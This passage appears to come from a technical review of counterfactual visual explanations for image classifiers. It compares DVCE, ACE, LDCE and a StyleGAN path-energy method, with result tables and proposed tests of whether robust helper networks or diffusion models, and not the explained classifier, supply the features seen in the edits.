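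| Share of "yes" answers | DVCE | $\ell_{1.5}$ search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion's images often looked realistic without showing the target class. In one attempt to turn a siamang into a gorilla, it left the photograph almost unchanged, and 80% of raters called the result realistic while 20% saw meaningful features. In another, from a jellyfish to a brain coral, it changed the image considerably but added no features of the coral. The ratings are good evidence that a diffusion model improves a robust network's edits, but for standard networks the paper offers only example images.

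### Readable edits for an untrained network

Väth and colleagues tested the borrowed gradient on a larger scale. They ran DVCE on 300 ImageNet photographs with a similar target class for each, such as leopard for a cheetah, and then repeated the search without the projection. One of the networks was an untrained AlexNet with random weights. The last two columns show how often a separate ImageNet classifier, a UNet, assigned the edited image to the target class.

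| Explained classifier | Valid, with projection | Valid, without | UNet agrees, with projection | UNet agrees, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the helper) | 84% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 43% | 6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 83% | 40% | 5% |
| Swin-L | 90% | 71% | 45% | 6% |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 0% | 22% | 1% |

The untrained network has learned nothing about leopards that an edit could show. Yet with the projection, other classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of its edits to the target class, compared with 0% to 4% without it. The robust gradient must have added the target-class features to those edits.

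Without the robust gradient, AlexNet's and ConvNeXt-L's own gradients changed the label in 98% and 83% of cases, but the UNet rarely gave the edited images the same label. The explained classifier's own gradient is therefore usually enough to change its label, and the robust gradient can add recognisable features. When DVCE uses both, noise may change the label while the viewer attributes the change to the features. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that the explained classifier does not assign to the target. This would remove all the untrained network's edits, but not those whose label changed because of noise.

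Farid and colleagues conclude that the robust classifier confounds DVCE's edits. In their examples, DVCE produces much the same pictures with only the robust classifier as it does with both classifiers.

Other observations suggest that the explained classifier has some influence, and that the edits are not simply the robust network's own counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues found that the robust network adds watermark-like text to its Granny Smith apples. When Augustin and colleagues used that same network as the helper for Swin and ConvNeXt, the text disappeared. Either those classifiers do not associate the text with apples, or the helper's smaller share of the step was too weak to produce it. In the experiment by Väth and colleagues, the helper classified only 28% of ConvNeXt-L's edits as the target class, compared with 84% of its own.

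Augustin and colleagues also replaced the helper with two other robust networks and found that the edits varied no more than they do between random seeds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since robust networks may share most of their visible features. Changing the explained classifier while keeping the helper fixed is more informative, but they compared those edits only by eye.

### Searching through a diffusion filter

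Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) use no robust classifier in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary attack but passes the image through a diffusion model before the classifier evaluates it:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L\bigl(F_\tau(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

Here $L$ is the explained classifier's loss for the target class $y'$. The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to the image, up to a moderate level $\tau$, and then removes it with the diffusion model. This probably removes faint patterns added by the attack too, so the attack has to make changes that survive the filter. The procedure for changing a photograph of a face to "smiling" is as follows.

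1. PGD changes the pixels for 50 steps, with no limit on the size of the edit. It computes each gradient through both the classifier and the diffusion model.
2. ACE compares the result with the original and marks the areas that changed most.
3. The diffusion model redraws the marked areas, while ACE keeps the original pixels everywhere else.

The last step removes side effects. The filter may alter a person's hair while the attack works on the mouth, and a viewer might then think the hair mattered.

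The classifier's weights never change, but the attack in step 1 searches for a counterfactual of the filter and classifier together. If the two always ran together in practice, the edit would explain that combined system. To know whether the edit also works on the classifier alone, one has to run the classifier on the finished image without the filter. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the classifier assigned the final image to the target class in 99.9% of cases for smiling and 99.4% for age.

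An ablation partly tests whether these label changes depend on leftover noise. Jeanneret and colleagues passed the images from step 1 through the diffusion model again, using more and finer steps than the attack used. The label change survived in about 93% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the coarser steps. Most changes therefore don't depend on a pattern that works only with one exact filter. They could still depend on faint patterns that this diffusion model tends to preserve, because both versions of the filter use the same model.

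### Measuring distance with robust features

Zaher and colleagues use the robust network as a ruler. Their method searches for a path of images from the photograph to a member of the target class. An image generator, StyleGAN, draws each image $g(z_i)$ from a short code $z_i$, and a robust ResNet-50 measures the steps between them:

$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\,\bigl\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\|_2^2.$$

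The path has $T$ steps, and $h_k$ gives the $N_k$ activations of the robust network's layer $k$. This quantity, called the path energy, is low when the path is short and its steps are similar in length. Suppose a straight path has a total length of 1 in robust features and $T=10$. Ten equal steps give an energy of 0.5, while a single jump followed by nine steps of zero length gives 5.

In the first phase, the search fixes both ends of the path, the original dog and a real cat from the dataset, and spends 200 steps adjusting the images in between to lower $E$. In the second, it lets the cat end move and minimises $E+\lambda\,\ell(f(g(z_T)),y')$ for 300 steps, where $f$ is the classifier being explained. The energy pulls the end of the path back towards the dog, while the classification loss keeps it on the "cat" side. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001. Every 50 steps, the method multiplies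 it by five and moves the end of the path to the image closest to the original that the classifier already labels "cat", then adds new images to restore the original number.

Noise that barely affects the robust network's features adds almost nothing to $E$, although the paper states that this metric heavily penalizes adversarial directions. The generator and the real cat image at the start must therefore be what mainly keeps such noise out.

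The table shows results for StyleGAN2 on AFHQ, a dataset of cats, dogs and wild animals. Plain descent lowers only the classification loss. The two Riemannian methods adjust each step using a metric built from pixels or from a standard classifier's features. Robust FID replaces the usual scoring network with a robust one, and LPIPS measures perceptual distance from the original. Lower is better for all three scores.

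| Method | Valid | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 |
| Plain descent | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 |
| Riemannian, pixels | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 |
| Zaher and colleagues | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 |

The path method produces clearly more realistic images that stay closer to the originals, at similar validity. Robust FID is probably biased towards a method that optimises robust features, but the path method also scores better on ordinary FID and LPIPS. In a separate experiment, the path method's edits for a standard classifier were also more realistic than those from plain descent on a robust classifier (FID 8.5 against 13.2).

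It is less clear how much of this the robust metric contributes. The other methods start from the original photograph, whereas this one starts from a real member of the target class, which makes a realistic result much easier to produce. When Zaher and colleagues used only the early layers of the robust network, robust FID rose to 12.2, still far better than any competitor's. Giving the other methods the same starting example would show what the metric adds.

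The choice of starting example has little effect on the outcome. When the same cat was edited using 15 different dogs as starting points, the finished edits differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs do. But the classifier being explained also plays a small part. It has no influence on the path in the first phase, and in the second it mainly determines how far the endpoint can move back towards the original. The edit is therefore good evidence of roughly where the classifier switches labels between a particular cat and a dog, but weaker evidence of which features make it switch.

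### Doing without a robust helper

LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, uses the diffusion model to filter noise from the explained classifier's gradient. Many diffusion models can estimate the noise in an image with or without being given a class name. The difference between the two estimates points towards images more typical of the class than of images in general. This is the same decomposition as in the energy-based reading of a classifier. LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient at every position of a compressed version of the image. It keeps the gradient where the angle between the two is within a threshold, set at 45° to 55° in the experiments, and sets it to zero elsewhere.

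Because the class direction only deletes parts of the gradient, LDCE seems safer than borrowing a gradient. But deletion can also create meaning. In Stable Diffusion, the model behind one version of LDCE, each position has four values, and a random direction in four dimensions is within 50° of a given one with probability

$$\frac{\alpha-\sin\alpha\cos\alpha}{\pi}\approx 12\%\qquad(\alpha=50^\circ).$$

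If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction at each position, LDCE would keep it at about one position in eight, where it pointed roughly towards the target class. LDCE then rescales what remains to a fixed length. In principle, it could therefore produce readable edits even for an untrained network, and running it on one would show how strong this effect is.

Farid and colleagues compared LDCE with DVCE on 10,000 ImageNet images, using a standard ResNet-50, but a robust one for the $\ell_{1.5}$ search. Split FID compares edited versions of half the images with the unedited other half, so a method gains nothing by leaving images unchanged.

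| Method | Valid | Split FID | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_{1.5}$ search, robust network | 83.8% | 28.4 | 25 |
| DVCE | 84.0% | 29.0 | 24 |
| LDCE without the angle check | 98.4% | 27.1 | 41 |
| LDCE, diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 83.1% | 19.3 | 42 |
| LDCE, Stable Diffusion | 84.4% | 26.5 | 41 |

A robust helper is evidently not needed for validity or realism, although LDCE changes the pixels more. The angle check lowers validity by about 15 percentage points, which suggests that some label changes depended on the parts of the gradient it removes.

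LDCE and ACE also share a benchmark of three pairs of ImageNet classes. The table shows the $\ell_2$ version of ACE and the version of LDCE trained on ImageNet. Similarity to the original image is computed from the features of a self-supervised network, and higher values mean a closer match.

| Classes | Method | Valid | Split FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | ACE | 81% | 98.4 | 0.90 |
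| | LDCE | 88% | 107.2 | 0.78 |
| Cheetah and cougar | ACE | 95% | 102.5 | 0.88 |
| | LDCE | 100% | 91.8 | 0.62 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | ACE | 97% | 160.4 | 0.78 |
| | LDCE | 99% | 140.7 | 0.63 |

Farid and colleagues say that LDCE is better on nearly all criteria. It is more often valid, and more realistic for two of the three pairs, but ACE's edits are closer to the original for all three. On high-resolution celebrity faces edited for smiling, ACE was also more realistic, with a split FID of 20.2 to 22.0 against LDCE's 25.8. LDCE's diffusion model had no special training on faces for that test.

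Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object to robust helpers because viewers may attribute the helper's features to the explained classifier. Their method, presented in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, uses a class activation map to choose which part of the image to edit. This heat map shows the areas that most support the original label. Stable Diffusion then redraws the chosen part repeatedly. Before each new attempt, the method adjusts the starting code using the explained classifier's gradient, which it sets to zero outside the chosen area.

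Luu and colleagues prove that the angle between this pruned gradient and the full one is less than 90°. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ the pruned one, then $u\cdot v=\|v\|^2$, so the cosine of the angle is $\|v\|/\|u\|$. If the area contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the angle is 60°. A small step still lowers the loss, but more slowly, so the method needs more steps.

However, the method also gives Stable Diffusion a text description of the target class. Given the words "Persian cat", Stable Diffusion can draw long, fluffy fur without any classifier. The method therefore replaces the robust classifier with another network that already has information about the target class, so the original objection still applies. Augustin and colleagues had chosen a diffusion model without labels to avoid this problem.

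### Whether the helper supplies the meaning

A readable edit, such as one that adds ears, can mislead if a faint pattern changed the label rather than the ears. Using a robust classifier to help make the edit increases this risk, because it can add ears even when the standard classifier ignores them. The edit then looks plausible but is unfaithful to the standard classifier. An edit that looks like noise would have been faithful, though people couldn't interpret it.

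The explained classifier does still assign the edited image a different label, which is easy to check, but this check applies to the image as a whole. The results for DVCE without the projection show that noise alone can often change the label, so we cannot conclude from validity that the ears changed it.

Another reply, which fits ACE best, is that the filter removes only changes that no real photograph would contain. Leaving these out matters little to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats ordinary photographs, but it hides the most important fact from a developer who needs to know whether an attacker can fool the classifier. The reply also holds only if the filter adds nothing of its own. Farid and colleagues found distorted faces and bodies in some edits and attribute them mostly to the diffusion model. They also warn that the model's social biases may appear in the explanations.

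The most convincing replies come from testing the suggested feature without the helper. ACE's edits from "young" to "old" often added a frown, so Jeanneret and colleagues photographed a person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Other edits suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones as a smile. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These are single cases, but no diffusion model had edited the photographs.

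Farid and colleagues did something similar with more images. Their edits suggested that a ResNet-50 fails to recognise young bald eagles because they lack white heads, mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas, and confuses closed-toe sandals with running shoes. They collected 50 new photographs for each error, and the network got 88%, 74% and 48% of them wrong. The edits had therefore revealed real weaknesses, although the error rates don't prove that the network misses young eagles because they lack white heads.

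Planting a cue in the training data would allow a more controlled test. One could train two copies of a smile classifier, one on ordinary photographs and the other on a selection in which nearly everyone who smiles wears glasses. The edits for both copies would use the same robust helper and diffusion model, neither trained on the altered selection. Before making any edits, one would check on real photographs that glasses change the second copy's prediction. If the edits describe the explained classifier, they should add glasses only for the second copy, but if the helper supplies the meaning, they should show much the same smile for both.

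The cue has to be something the diffusion model can draw. A coloured square in the corner would be easier to plant, but a filter might erase it as unrealistic, and its absence would then show only the filter's limits. ACE and DVCE would probably give different results. ACE takes its direction only from the explained classifier, so it should add glasses if the filter doesn't remove them. DVCE might add glasses too, but its robust gradient would keep adding a smile whether or not the classifier used one.

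A third copy could be trained on photographs in which every smiling face carries a pattern too faint to see. If its predictions did not depend on the mouth at all, a recognizable smile in its edits could only have come from the helper or the diffusion model.
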